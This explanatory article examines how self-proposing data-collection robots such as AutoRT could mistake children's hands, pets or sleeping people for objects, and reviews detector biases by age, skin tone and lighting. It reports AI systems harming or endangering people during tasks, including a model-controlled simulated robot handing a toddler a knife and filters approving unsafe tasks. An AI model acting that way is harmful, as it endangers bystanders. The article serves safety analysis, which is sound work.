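# Mistaking People, Children and Pets for Objects When Robots Propose Their Own Tasks

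## How does a robot propose its own tasks?

Some robots that gather training data choose their own tasks. A camera photographs the scene in front of the robot, an AI model describes the picture in words, and the same model or another one suggests things to do with the objects named. Suppose such a robot stops at a kitchen counter. The picture shows a mug, a sponge and, at the left edge, a child's hand on the worktop, with the rest of the child out of frame. If the model lists "mug, sponge, hand", the system has the information it needs to leave the scene alone. If it lists only "mug, sponge", the robot may reach for the sponge with the hand right beside it. If it lists "mug, sponge, glove", the robot may try to pick up the child's hand.

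In task proposal, a vision-language model (VLM) or a language model suggests things for the robot to do in the scene in front of it. The VLM, which takes images and text and answers in text, describes the picture in words. A language model reads and writes only text.

### Why teams hand over the choice

Robots learn to handle objects from recordings of earlier attempts, and these recordings are scarce. Text and photographs for training other AI models already exist on the web, but robot data is created only when a robot moves, which takes up hardware and staff. *RoboGene* (2026), which presents a system for generating robot tasks, argues that recording new objects, scenes and skills matters more than simply having more recordings.

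Engineers can scale up one narrow task without a model to propose tasks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which seven robot arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 hours of robot time. Human operators can add a variety of tasks by steering robots remotely (teleoperation), but then every robot needs a person. In *AutoRT* (2024), Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues set out to run a fleet with many more robots than supervisors, in rooms whose contents nobody had catalogued. Such a fleet needs a way to decide, after every attempt, what each robot does next.

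A very simple program can propose tasks by pairing a random verb from a fixed list with the name of an object in view, but some of these tasks are impossible, such as "open keyboard". Ahn and colleagues checked 75 tasks from such a program and 75 from a language model. They found that 52% of the program's tasks were feasible, compared with 83% of the language model's. When asked for gardening or cleaning tasks, the language model stayed on theme 61% of the time, compared with 27% for the simple program.

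### AutoRT, step by step

Google DeepMind announced AutoRT in January 2024. It is still the best-documented system in which robots propose their own tasks, because its makers published the full prompts. Each robot has a wheeled base, one arm and a camera on its head.

The robot begins with a map of the rooms. A VLM converts each detected object into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for things with similar meanings, and the map stores the vector with the object's position. The team made the map once for each environment and copied it to every robot. To pick a destination, the software compares the stored vectors with the average vector of about seventy names from earlier robot projects, including "apple", "drawer", "sponge" and "human", and draws a place at random with better odds for closer matches. One name in seventy can shift the average only slightly, and Ahn and colleagues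 never varied the list to measure the effect of "human", but any effect would be to send robots towards people.

When the robot reaches its destination, its camera takes an image, and the VLM writes a description of the scene and names five objects in it. In one example, the objects are soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge. From then until it chooses a task, the system uses only text.

A language model now receives a prompt made up of a role (a robot working in an office), a set of rules, the VLM's text and a request for tasks. The rules are the robot constitution, and they come in groups:

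- Foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, starting with the one that forbids a robot to injure a human being. The team cut Asimov's clause about harm through inaction. It also ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience, since people might ask for things that would endanger the robots.
- Safety rules bar sharp objects, electrical objects and, in rule S1, living beings: "This robot shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things."
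- Embodiment rules cover what the hardware cannot do, such as lifting anything heavier than a book or using two arms.
- A guidance rule has room for an optional request from the user, such as "collect gardening tasks".

The rest of the prompt depends on the collect policy, which is the program, learned controller or human operator that will carry out the task. AutoRT had a scripted program that lowers the gripper onto an object, closes the gripper and lifts; RT-2, a learned controller from the same laboratory; and people at remote controls. The software picks one of them at random for each episode, with odds that depend on how many robots each person is watching. For human operators, the prompt asks for ten tasks and rules out boring pick-and-place. For the scripted program, it asks for three tasks, each consisting of "pick" and an object's name, and includes the object names but not the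 scene description.

Another language model call, the task filter, then accepts or rejects each proposal. Its prompt contains the constitution again, a summary of what each collect policy can do, and the proposed tasks, one per line. For each task, the model returns either a suitable policy or a reason for rejection. The software picks a random task from the accepted ones that suit the policy it drew, and the robot attempts it. A program scores how much the recording differs from earlier ones, and the cycle starts again.

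Over seven months, 53 robots ran this loop in four office buildings and recorded about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions. (The count is 52 robots in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024).) At peak times, more than 20 worked at once. One person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones, and had to keep every robot outside a barricaded area in sight. People moved freely through the offices, kitchens and cafeterias where the robots worked. Each day, staff also scattered a changing selection of objects, including plastic toys, around the rooms to give the VLM more to name.

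The split between collect policies is lopsided:

| Collect policy | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pick | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

In about nineteen out of twenty episodes, the language model chose the target from a bare list of nouns. Google DeepMind describes the operation as safe. That is some evidence about adults in offices with a supervisor watching, but very little about small children and pets, because they are rare in office buildings.

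### A rule made of words

Rule S1 can protect that child only if the VLM's description identifies a living being, because the language model can apply the rule only to text. If the description contains "hand" or "child", the model can connect a task with a human and decline it. If it contains "glove" instead, "pick glove" is a task about clothing, and neither the proposing call nor the filtering call has a reason to reject it, even if both follow the constitution. If the VLM leaves the hand out, "pick sponge" also seems acceptable, and the arm comes down next to the child.

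If the scene description mistakes a person for an object, neither more rules nor a better language model would correct the mistake. The filter can't check the description against the picture, because it works from the proposed tasks, which contain even less than the description. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the general weakness, listing among AutoRT's limitations an information bottleneck between the scene description and the language model, through which errors from invented objects or blurred images can reach later steps.

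Correct naming is necessary, then, but it may not be enough. S1 covers all "living things", which literally includes plants. Yet when the team asked for gardening tasks, the language model proposed removing dead leaves from a plant and moving a potted plant to a sunnier spot. Both tasks are fine, and a model that applied S1 literally would be useless for gardening, but the example suggests that the model interprets the rule loosely. It is unclear how it would apply S1 to something described vaguely, such as a "small figure" or "something furry". The filter also let through 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks in one sample, even without vague wording.

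A miss, or false negative, occurs when a living being is present and the check does not report it. In the counter scene, this happens when the child's hand is there but the description lists only a glove, or nothing at all. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the check reports a living being that isn't there, as when the description lists a hand but the counter holds only a rubber glove. Recall is the share of cases with a living being present in which the check reports one. For example, a check might be tested on 200 pictures of the counter, 100 with the child's hand and 100 with only the glove. If it reports a hand in 90 of the first 100, it has ten misses and a recall of 90%. If it also reports a hand in 20 of the glove pictures, it has 20 false alarms, but its recall is still 90%.

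A check that reports a hand in every picture has 100% recall, but it would stop the robot from doing any work. A miss is still much worse than a false alarm, because after a miss the robot can injure someone, while a false alarm only makes it skip one episode, and AutoRT had tens of thousands. Ahn and colleagues likewise prefer a filter that rejects too many tasks to one that rejects too few. Their recall figures measure how many of the unsuitable tasks the filter rejected, including tasks that were too heavy or needed two arms, so they do not show how often the VLM recognised a person.

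### Systems since AutoRT

Newer systems have mostly stopped using one model to process the image and another that receives only text. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a design in which a single multimodal model acts as an orchestrator. It takes in camera images and the user's request, breaks the job into steps, checks whether each step has succeeded, and calls other software as tools, including a separate action model that turns instructions into movement. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can look up the weather forecast and then instruct the action model to pack the rain jacket. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest models divide the work in the same way and are better at detecting people nearby. General-purpose models can now also control a robot arm directly.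 *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 22% of attempts on a set of 42 simulated tasks without any robot-specific training, outperforming several models built to control robots.

This is an improvement for the child at the counter, because the planner's input still includes the hand when it chooses a task and is no longer limited to five nouns. But the planner must still recognise the hand as a hand. If it mistakes the hand for a glove, it will instruct the action model to act on a glove. The Google systems also start from a user's request, so a person has at least set the goal.

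Some other recent systems that invent their own tasks, as AutoRT did, state no rule about living beings. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm at Princeton University play with objects on a table unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. At the start of each episode, a VLM writes one instruction based on the camera image, and a learned controller carries it out. The paper's example prompt tells the VLM to "ignore anything that's not on the gray table" and to come up with a short task, but it does not mention people or animals. The safety filter limits how far the joints may move and keeps the arm inside its workspace, which protects the robot and the set-up but does not distinguish a hand from a toy. The prompt also encourages the VLM to vary its nouns, for instance by writing "object" in place of "block". An instruction such as "push the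 object forward" does not identify the object, so it provides no basis for applying a rule like S1.

*RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps AutoRT's bottleneck. Its VLM first lists every candidate object by name and shape (a lemon is "oval", a strawberry "conical"), and the planning step may use only what is on the list. This guards against tasks with objects that do not exist, but not against wrong names, so a hand listed as a glove would still be allowed. The list does not record whether an object is alive. The paper sets no rule about people or animals, although its stated aim is to take humans out of the collection loop altogether.

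Both teams used robot arms at laboratory tables, where they could reasonably expect no children or pets, and they may have had unpublished lab rules. AutoRT needed S1 because its robots drove around among people. The gap would start to matter if someone moved the newer software into a home or office without adding such a rule.

Another way to limit the risk is to have the robot choose from a fixed list of tasks instead of inventing its own. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM a library of eight tasks, such as opening a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand, and had it pick those that the current scene allowed. The software then favoured the tasks at which the robot had recently done worst. One run produced 456 episodes in six hours, with 30 human interventions to rearrange the objects. Because the tasks mention only cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and its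 stand, a hand cannot become the named target, even if the VLM misreads the picture. The arm may still hit a hand that lies between it and the mug, and the paper has no rule for that case either. A fixed library also limits variety, which is what led teams to let robots propose tasks, and Fang and colleagues name larger, open-ended sets of tasks as their next step.

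## How does a person or an animal become the object of a task?

A fixed list of tasks keeps a robot from naming a person's hand as its target. Robots that invent their own tasks have no such limit, and a person or an animal can end up in or under the gripper in at least seven ways. There appears to be no published case of such a robot grabbing or pushing a person or an animal by mistake. The routes in the table are inferred from the design of these systems, though experiments with bowls, cups and knives have reproduced parts of some of them.

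| Route | Example | Step where the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The VLM lists the mug and the sponge but not the child's hand between them | Scene description |
| Wrong label | The VLM calls a sleeping cat a cushion, or an infant a doll | Scene description |
| Part taken for a thing | The VLM lists a hand as a glove, a foot as a shoe, or long hair on a sofa as a scarf | Scene description |
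| Attached thing | The VLM correctly lists a sleeve, a cup or a chair, but not the person wearing, holding or sitting on it | Scene description |
| Rule not applied | The text mentions a person, and the language model approves a task with or beside them anyway | Task proposal or task filter |
| Wrong spot | The task is "pick sponge", but the software that locates the sponge returns a point on the hand | Locating the target |
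| Stale view | Someone reaches in after the camera took the picture | Between picture and grasp |

All of these require the robot to be near a living being, and AutoRT's navigation makes that likely. The software looks for places that match a list of names, which Ahn and colleagues chose to favour places with easy tasks. The list includes "human", but also "coffee machine", "fridge", "sink", "microwave oven" and "white chair", and people gather around all of these. The word "human" probably matters less than the others, because the map shows only where people were on the day the team made it, while a coffee machine stays in place. The software gives the best-matching place on the map a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, then draws a destination with odds proportional to the score, so a place scoring 0.8 comes up twice as often as one scoring 0.4.

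### The cat and the teddy bear

Suppose a cat is asleep on a low table, and AutoRT has selected the scripted picking program for this episode. If the VLM's list of names includes "cat", rule S1 should keep it out of the proposed tasks. If "pick cat" is proposed anyway, the task filter can still reject it.

The filter's prompt includes fourteen sample tasks with the desired answers. "Pick person" is rejected under rule F1, because the robot must not harm a person, while "grab the teddy bear" is given to the scripted program. None of the samples involves an animal, a body part or clothing that somebody is wearing, so the model has to use S1 to extend the rejection from people to cats. That is probably easy for it. But if the VLM has called the cat a teddy bear, the filter receives a task almost identical to one that its examples approve.

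An infant listed as a doll would likewise become the object of a task, and "Pick up a bouncy doll" is among the sample tasks that Ahn and colleagues print. Toys were routine targets for these robots. But in a separate test of the constitution, the team included lifelike toy animals among the things the robot should not touch, along with people and sharp items, presumably as stand-ins for real animals. A filter that relies only on the word "toy" cannot distinguish these toys from the ones the robot may handle.

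The risk also depends on the collect policy. The prompts for human operators and for RT-2 contain five descriptions of the room as well as the object names. If a cat is labelled "teddy bear" but one description mentions "a cat sleeping on a blanket", the language model might detect the contradiction. The prompt for the scripted program, which ran most of the episodes, contains only the names. A human operator also looks at the scene before anything moves. In the sample where the filter let through 14 unsuitable tasks, all 14 were meant for operators, who refused them. That sample therefore contains no filter failure on a scripted task, which counts in AutoRT's favour, but it doesn't measure how often the VLM had misnamed something.

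Some descriptions don't indicate whether a thing is alive. One of the two VLMs that Ahn and colleagues compared, FlexCap, gave more detail about colour, which led to proposals such as "Pick up the blue and yellow object". A toddler in blue and yellow pyjamas fits that description. A filter could reject any task whose target is described only as an "object", but this would also exclude some harmless episodes.

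Yin and colleagues prompt the VLM in their table-top system to look first for any object outside a taped square and, if there is one, to order the arm to move it towards the centre of the table. This keeps the objects within reach. But a person who reaches in from the side puts a hand in that same outer strip. If the VLM counts the hand as an object, moving it becomes the robot's next task, ahead of everything else on the table.

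A person or animal detector that works from the camera image could catch a wrong label or an omission in the VLM's list, because it does not depend on that list. A presence sensor would register something on the low table, but it would also register a cushion there.

### Shoes, sleeves and chairs

Ahn and colleagues also report the proposals "Move the shoe from the floor to the counter" and "Put the plaid shirt in the bag". Both are sensible if the shoe is empty and the shirt is lying on a chair, but if someone is wearing them, a robot that carried out either task would be pulling at a person.

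Listing a hand as a glove is a mistake that a better VLM would not make. But even a better VLM could list a worn shirt as a shirt, which is accurate but omits that somebody is wearing it. AutoRT prompts the VLM for the names of objects, not the relations between them, so more accurate naming does not help with a worn sleeve or a held cup.

Occupied chairs are a difficult case because AutoRT's constitution encourages the robot to push chairs. Rule E1, on heavy objects, explains that the robot "cannot move a couch but it can push plastic chairs". To test the filter, the team wrote a deliberately unsafe prompt whose sample tasks include "push chair person is sitting on". A language model can reject that task because the wording mentions the person. But if the VLM lists only "chair", the proposal will be "push chair", which E1 permits.

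To catch these cases, a check has to locate every person and the target in the image, and refuse the task if the target overlaps a person or lies close to one. A person detector can find the people if enough of each person is in view. Contact force could also help catch the mistake, but only once the robot is already pulling. AutoRT's robots pause when the force on their joints exceeds a threshold, and a sleeve with an arm in it resists more than an empty one.

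### When the hand is correctly named

In the example of the child at the kitchen counter, suppose the VLM correctly lists "mug, sponge, hand". The language model applies S1 and proposes "pick mug" and "pick sponge", but not "pick hand". The filter receives these two proposals without the original list and accepts both, and the software chooses one at random.

AutoRT's published prompts contain no instruction to leave a scene alone because a person is in it. S1 applies to each task separately, and "pick sponge" does not obviously involve a human. Correctly recognizing the child's hand therefore keeps the robot from targeting it, but the robot may still reach for an object beside it. The information that would have protected the hand is lost between two calls to a language model.

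The published sample tasks include a milder version, "Move the tripod further from the person". The VLM recognised the person and passed the word to the language model, which treated the person as a landmark. S1 bars tasks "involving" humans, and this one would have an arm lifting a tripod beside somebody, even if its aim could be called considerate. One of the filter's own examples applies S1 just as loosely, approving a task to pour a kettle into a plant. Rules in a prompt reduce such lapses but do not end them. When Ahn and colleagues set up scenes with people, toy animals and sharp items, and put the constitution in both prompts, five of the 30 tasks that survived filtering were still unsafe.

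More recent models have the same gap between knowing a rule and acting on it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always safe. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate real-world rates. It also doesn't clearly show that the model recognised a toddler and ignored the rule, because the team attributes much of the trouble to models misunderstanding their surroundings, which is closer to a labelling error.

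This route is the easiest to block. When the VLM's description contains the right word, a few lines of ordinary code can search it for words such as "person", "hand", "child" and "cat", and cancel the whole episode on a match. The code would also cancel for "hand towel" and "cat food", but skipping an episode does little harm. The search has to run on the VLM's full text, because the proposed tasks no longer contain the word.

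### Finding the sponge

AutoRT now has an approved task, "pick sponge", and needs a position for the arm to go to. The picking code in Ahn and colleagues passes the object's name to a function called find_object. If the function finds nothing, the episode ends. If it returns a position, the arm goes there, and no later line of the code checks what is at that position. If the function returns a point on the child's hand, the arm will descend on the hand, even though all the text produced before that step was correct.

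Ahn and colleagues do not publish the code for find_object or break down its errors. The scripted program failed in 79% of its episodes, about 58,000 in all, and an unknown share of those failures must have happened because an arm went to the wrong place.

Other teams have documented the error with objects. *FIT-MAC* (2026), which describes a control system for robot arms, includes a run in which the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. A detector found the candidate bowls, but a VLM chose the one next to a small baking dish, and the controller grasped it without trouble. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) reports similar failures when a robot has to fetch a user's own item from among lookalikes. The matching step can select a lookalike, which the robot then handles. With more than one camera, the software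 can also select the right item in one view and a lookalike in another, which makes the arm's movements unstable.

A locator may also return a point when it should return nothing. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports an adversarial test in which the model was asked to point to a bag of sea salt and vinegar crisps, but the scene contained only the jalapeño flavour in similar packaging. The model pointed to the jalapeño bag. AutoRT's rule of ending the episode when the object is missing works only if the locator then returns nothing. If somebody has taken the sponge away, a locator that makes this error will point to whatever looks most like a sponge.

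*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the closest case to a hand resting on a sponge, using a knife instead of a hand. Learned controllers ran real robot arms with instructions such as "pick up the pear and put it on the bowl", and in ordinary scenes they succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the team laid a knife on the target, the arms grasped the knife in the cup and pear tasks. When the team put cups in the arm's path, the arm knocked them over in two of the three tasks. Both set-ups produced the unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials. The team chose the positions to cause failures and tested no people or animals, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would make such mistakes in a kitchen. But the results show that a competent controller with a correct instruction can still grasp the wrong thing when something lies on top of the target.

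Text checks can't catch this error because the text is correct. A person detector can catch it if the software compares the detector's output with the exact point the arm is about to visit. Another approach is to monitor the controller itself, and Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the controller's internal signals to recognise an unsafe movement as it develops and halt it. In simulation, this cut the share of unsafe episodes from 91% to 31% on familiar tasks and from 98% to 47% on unfamiliar ones. The team had built the test scenes to go wrong, and nobody has tried the method with a person's hand in the scene.

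### After the picture

Suppose the locator returns the right point, in the middle of the sponge, and the child then puts a hand on the sponge. The picking code in Ahn and colleagues does not take the hand into account, because it looks up the target's position only once, at the start of the episode. On each later step, the program moves the arm closer to that stored point. The gripper begins to close when it is 5 centimetres from the point and closes fully at 2 centimetres, and the program lifts it by 25 centimetres.

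Another rule covers an arm that stops before reaching its target. If the arm has not moved for ten time steps, the program closes the gripper and lifts, on the assumption that the arm has reached as far as it can. Ahn and colleagues wrote this rule for objects near the limit of the arm's reach, but an arm that has come to rest on a child's forearm meets the same condition. The force limit might pause the robot first, though the paper gives neither the threshold nor the way the pause interacts with the ten-step rule. Because a paused arm is also not moving, the pause itself might trigger the grasp.

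Learned controllers receive fresh camera images as they work, but those images prevent mistakes only if the software uses them to check the scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested controllers on *LIBERO*, a set of simulated household tasks on which many such controllers train. It removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and told the robot to pick it up. The arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of nonsense letters. These controllers had probably memorised a small number of layouts, and one trained on more varied scenes may do better.

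Using a large model to watch the live image adds a delay. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested models on judging, five times a second, whether a robot had finished its task, and counted each answer only from the moment it would have arrived. Slow models' answers were often out of date because the robot had moved in the meantime. A model asked "is there a hand near the gripper?" would have the same problem, and a child's hand can move in less time than most tasks take to finish.

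When the robot's view of the scene is out of date, only checks that keep running while the arm moves can help, such as a fast detector on live video, a presence sensor, a force limit, or a supervisor within reach of the stop button. The automatic checks could be connected to AutoRT's existing software, which tests a set of conditions after every time step to decide whether to switch from the current program to another. One of these could be that a person has entered the workspace, but the paper doesn't describe such a condition.

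### Accidents on record

The reported accidents closest to these routes are collisions and blows. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) covers a case in which engineers described the robot as working as intended. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), a Chinese article about who is liable when a delivery robot knocks over a child, describes two more. In Wuhan in June 2026, a two-year-old crouched down to play with a robot dog that another child was steering, and it struck her forehead. In Chaozhou in 2024, a restaurant's delivery robot hit a running child not yet four and cut the child's brow. Neither article mentions a robot that had proposed its own task.

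However, a case of mistaken identity could be hard to recognise from outside. As 方 points out, a video of an injury does not show whether the machine failed to recognise a person or received a wrong command, and the company usually holds the logs that would show which happened. AutoRT's records pair each episode's instruction with camera images, so anyone with access could run a person and animal detector over the opening images and read the instructions for those where it detected one. Ahn and colleagues report no such search.

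## Which living beings, and which views of them, are hardest to recognise?

A detector run over AutoRT's opening images would miss some kinds of people and animals far more often than others. Most measurements of this come from research on self-driving cars, which has large sets of labelled street photographs. They mainly cover whole, upright people several metres away. A robot arm gets closer and more awkward views, and nobody seems to have measured how well detectors work on several of them.

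### What a close-up leaves out

A photograph of a standing adult shows a head-and-shoulders outline, a face, an upright posture, and a size that fits the surroundings. A model can usually recognise a person with one of these cues missing. A robot's head camera tilted towards a worktop may capture none of them, and a wrist camera captures only the small area in front of the gripper.

| View | What is still visible | What an object could share with it |
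|---|---|---|
| Hand or forearm at the edge of the frame | Fingers, skin | A mannequin's or doll's arm |
| Gloved hand | Finger shape | An empty glove |
| Hand around a mug | Knuckles, part of a thumb | The mug takes up most of the outline |
| Back of a head | Hair | A wig, a furry cushion |
| Tail | A strip of fur | A scarf, a cat toy |
| Body under a blanket | A bulge | Bedding |

A sleeper under a blanket is probably the hardest to recognise, because the blanket hides both shape and colour. Breathing and warmth would reveal the sleeper, but a single ordinary photograph records neither.

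Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured which hidden body parts most often cause detectors to miss pedestrians. They ran eight detectors on street photographs from 31 European cities showing 194,909 pedestrians, with annotations marking 17 joints on each person and whether each was in view. Hidden legs raised miss rates the most. At a middling confidence threshold, ALFNet's miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden, but only about 4 points higher when the nose was. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall (about 8% at that threshold), but its miss rate was still almost 10 points higher when a knee was hidden.

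These figures may understate how much faces matter. A hidden eye often means only that the person has turned away, with the whole body still in view, whereas a hidden ankle often means that a parked car covers half the person. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of hidden legs. A detection counts only if the detector's box and the annotated box overlap by at least half, so a box drawn tightly around a visible head and shoulders could fail even though it would be good enough to keep a gripper away. Finally, the study describes people with some part hidden, but the robot at the counter sees only one part of a person.

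The same team sorted pedestrians by pose. Detectors missed more people who stood with straight legs close together than people in a walking stance, more people seen from the side than from the front or back, and more people with straight elbows than with bent ones. People often bend their elbows to hold a phone or carry something, so holding an object doesn't seem to make a whole person harder to detect. It may make a hand harder to recognise when the image shows only the hand, because the object may hide most of the fingers.

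This study has no count of people who were lying down, crawling or crouching. Its software grouped anyone with a knee bent by more than 12 degrees with walkers, so it would have classed a crouching person as a walker. This is a serious gap in the evidence for home robots, because small children spend much of their time on the floor, and adults who have fallen may be there too.

### Children

Children have the clearest documented disadvantage. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street photographs. Two annotators labelled 19,524 of the people in them as adults and 591 as children.

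| Photographs | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| All, average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Daytime, average | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night, average | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| All, Faster RCNN only | 5.2% | 26.1% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The night figures for children are shaky because the one dataset shot entirely at night includes only 68 children. Better detectors missed fewer children, but their miss rate for children was higher relative to their miss rate for adults. Faster RCNN, one of the two best detectors, missed children five times as often as adults.

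Li and colleagues suggest that size explains the gap, since children take up fewer pixels and the people the detectors missed also tended to be small in the picture. If that is the whole explanation, the gap should be smaller for an indoor robot, because a toddler a metre from the camera fills much of the frame. But children were also only 3% of the labelled people, and if the photographs used for training have a similar mix, the detectors had few children to learn from. That would still be a problem indoors. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate the two explanations.

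These children were all at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the results come from fairly easy views. The annotators also used a single "child" label, which groups a ten-year-old on the pavement with a baby. A baby on a rug lacks the upright posture and proportions of the people in these pictures.

### Skin tone and poor light

Li and colleagues found almost no average difference by skin tone, with detectors missing 29.7% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 30.2% of lighter-skinned ones. Three of the general-purpose detectors did show a significant gap, missing lighter-skinned people slightly more often. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports the opposite gap for the detector YOLOv5, which had a recall of 0.49 for people with darker skin and 0.55 for people with lighter skin on a standard collection of everyday photographs.

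The two results may be compatible. At street distances, skin covers few pixels and clothing covers many, so a detector can do well without relying on skin. In a close-up of a bare hand, most of what is visible is skin, a cue that a glove removes for people of any skin tone. If a model has learned hands mainly from lighter-skinned examples, the street result would not reveal it, but a test on cropped hands with a range of skin tones could.

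Poor light has a larger and better-documented effect. At night the average miss rate for adults doubled, and detectors missed 36.6% of women against 33.2% of men, although there had been no gap by day. Li and colleagues found no significant skin-tone gap at night either, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite another study in which detectors were 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. A data-collecting robot may well work in an office after hours, where it is also dim but there are no headlights.

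### When image models put people among the animals

Detectors mostly fail by reporting nothing. Classifiers, which assign a name to whatever is in the picture, have made offensive mistakes about people. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas".

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) is OpenAI's audit of CLIP, a model that compares a picture with a list of phrases and picks the closest. CLIP doesn't write descriptions of scenes as a VLM does, but some later VLMs process images with a component taken from it. The audit tested CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces. The labels covered men and women of seven racial groups, three words related to crime, and four non-human classes: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human class. The share was 14.4% for Black people,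 5.5% for White people and zero for East Asian people. For people aged up to 20 it was about 14%.

CLIP has to choose a label from a list, and the original list had no word for a child. Adding "child" partly fixed the result for young people. CLIP then put far fewer of them in the animal and crime classes, and for those aged 10 to 19 the combined share fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. A robot whose list of names has "doll" and "person" but no "baby" could mistake a baby for a doll in the same way.

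Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, later repeated the test on 14 CLIP-type models, using 597 studio portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts and adding "human being" to the labels. Models trained on two billion images were less likely to give a person a non-human label than models trained on 400 million. But with the larger dataset, the probability of labelling a Black man a criminal rose by 65% in the larger models, and for a Latino man by 69%. It fell in the smaller models.

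In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) had models label face crops from videos of thousands of paid or volunteer participants, using a standard list of 1,000 everyday classes plus "people" and "face". They counted a prediction as harmful when most of the model's top five labels were primates, "pig" or "cockroach". On average, this happened for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. Both rates were lower for BLIP-2, a newer model, at 44.5% and 6.7%, but the ratio between them was higher.

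The absolute rates here look inflated. The list had only two human labels, so at least three of a model's top five labels had to be something else, and many of the others were primates. A model could rank "people" and "face" at the top and still fail. The gap between groups is harder to explain this way, because the list was the same for every group.

When a robot labels a person as an animal, the mistake is offensive but less dangerous than labelling them as an object. AutoRT's rule S1 also covers animals, so a person listed as a gorilla would still be off limits. But the filter would accept the task "pick sweatshirt" even if the label referred to a person. Hazirbas and colleagues treated "sunglasses", "sweatshirt" and "lipstick" as possibly human labels and did not count them as harmful. That is reasonable for an audit of insults, but it leaves out the mistake that matters most for robots.

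### Real animals, toys and dolls

A good toy cat has the same outline as a sleeping cat, and similar fur. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) tested whether CLIP can tell real things from look-alikes such as toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. They collected about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of look-alikes in 16 categories, 12 of which are animals, from cats and dogs to scorpions. CLIP compared each picture with two phrases, typically "a photo of a real cat" and "an image of an object that looks like a cat".

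The best pair of phrases was right 81% of the time, compared with about 58% for always answering "look-alike". Other wordings did much worse, and several scored close to 58%, which is a problem for a robot whose prompt wasn't written with toys in mind.

The model did encode the difference, though. For each category, the team subtracted the average vector for the real things from the average vector for their look-alikes. They then averaged the results over categories to get a direction that roughly means "imitation". Scoring pictures along this direction alone was right 88% of the time, and combining it with a phrase reached about 95%. The team tested each category using a direction calculated only from the others, so whatever separates a toy car from a car also helps to separate a toy dog from a dog. The method could plausibly separate a doll from a baby too, but the collection has no human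 category, and nobody has published that test.

Accuracy also counts misses, such as calling a baby a doll, the same as false alarms, which are less serious. The 88% figure comes from the cut-off that gave the highest overall accuracy. A robot's designers would want to move the cut-off until almost no living thing counted as a toy, even if the robot then left many toys alone. Toys were routine targets for AutoRT, so this change would have limited what it could do.

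Close-ups make recognition harder. A single picture of a small hand with nothing else in frame gives little idea of scale, so the hand could be a doll's or a child's.

Some models often make the opposite mistake and take objects for people. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, showed six vision models pictures of objects that happen to look like faces, such as a pattern in wood. When asked what kind of face each picture showed, CLIP and two VLMs answered "Human" for roughly half, whereas human annotators had mostly described the faces as animals or cartoons. One of the VLMs, Qwen2-VL, also answered "Human" for every patch that the team had replaced with its average colour.

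An answer that stays the same after the face has gone gives no information about whether a person is there, even if it sounds cautious. The wording of the question probably contributed too, since asking what kind of face is shown presupposes a face. AutoRT's prompt asked for the names of objects, which may have the opposite effect and lead a model to call a hand a glove. Ahn and colleagues did not test this.

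There are almost no measurements of how well models recognise small pets and unusual species. A detector can report only the classes on its list, so a ferret or a tortoise may match none of them. A curled-up animal usually hides its face, legs and tail, so a model has few features to recognise it by.

### What the newest tests of VLMs cover

No published test appears to measure how often a current VLM recognises a child's hand at the edge of the frame, a person under a blanket or a curled-up cat in images from a robot's camera. Recent benchmarks test different but related problems.

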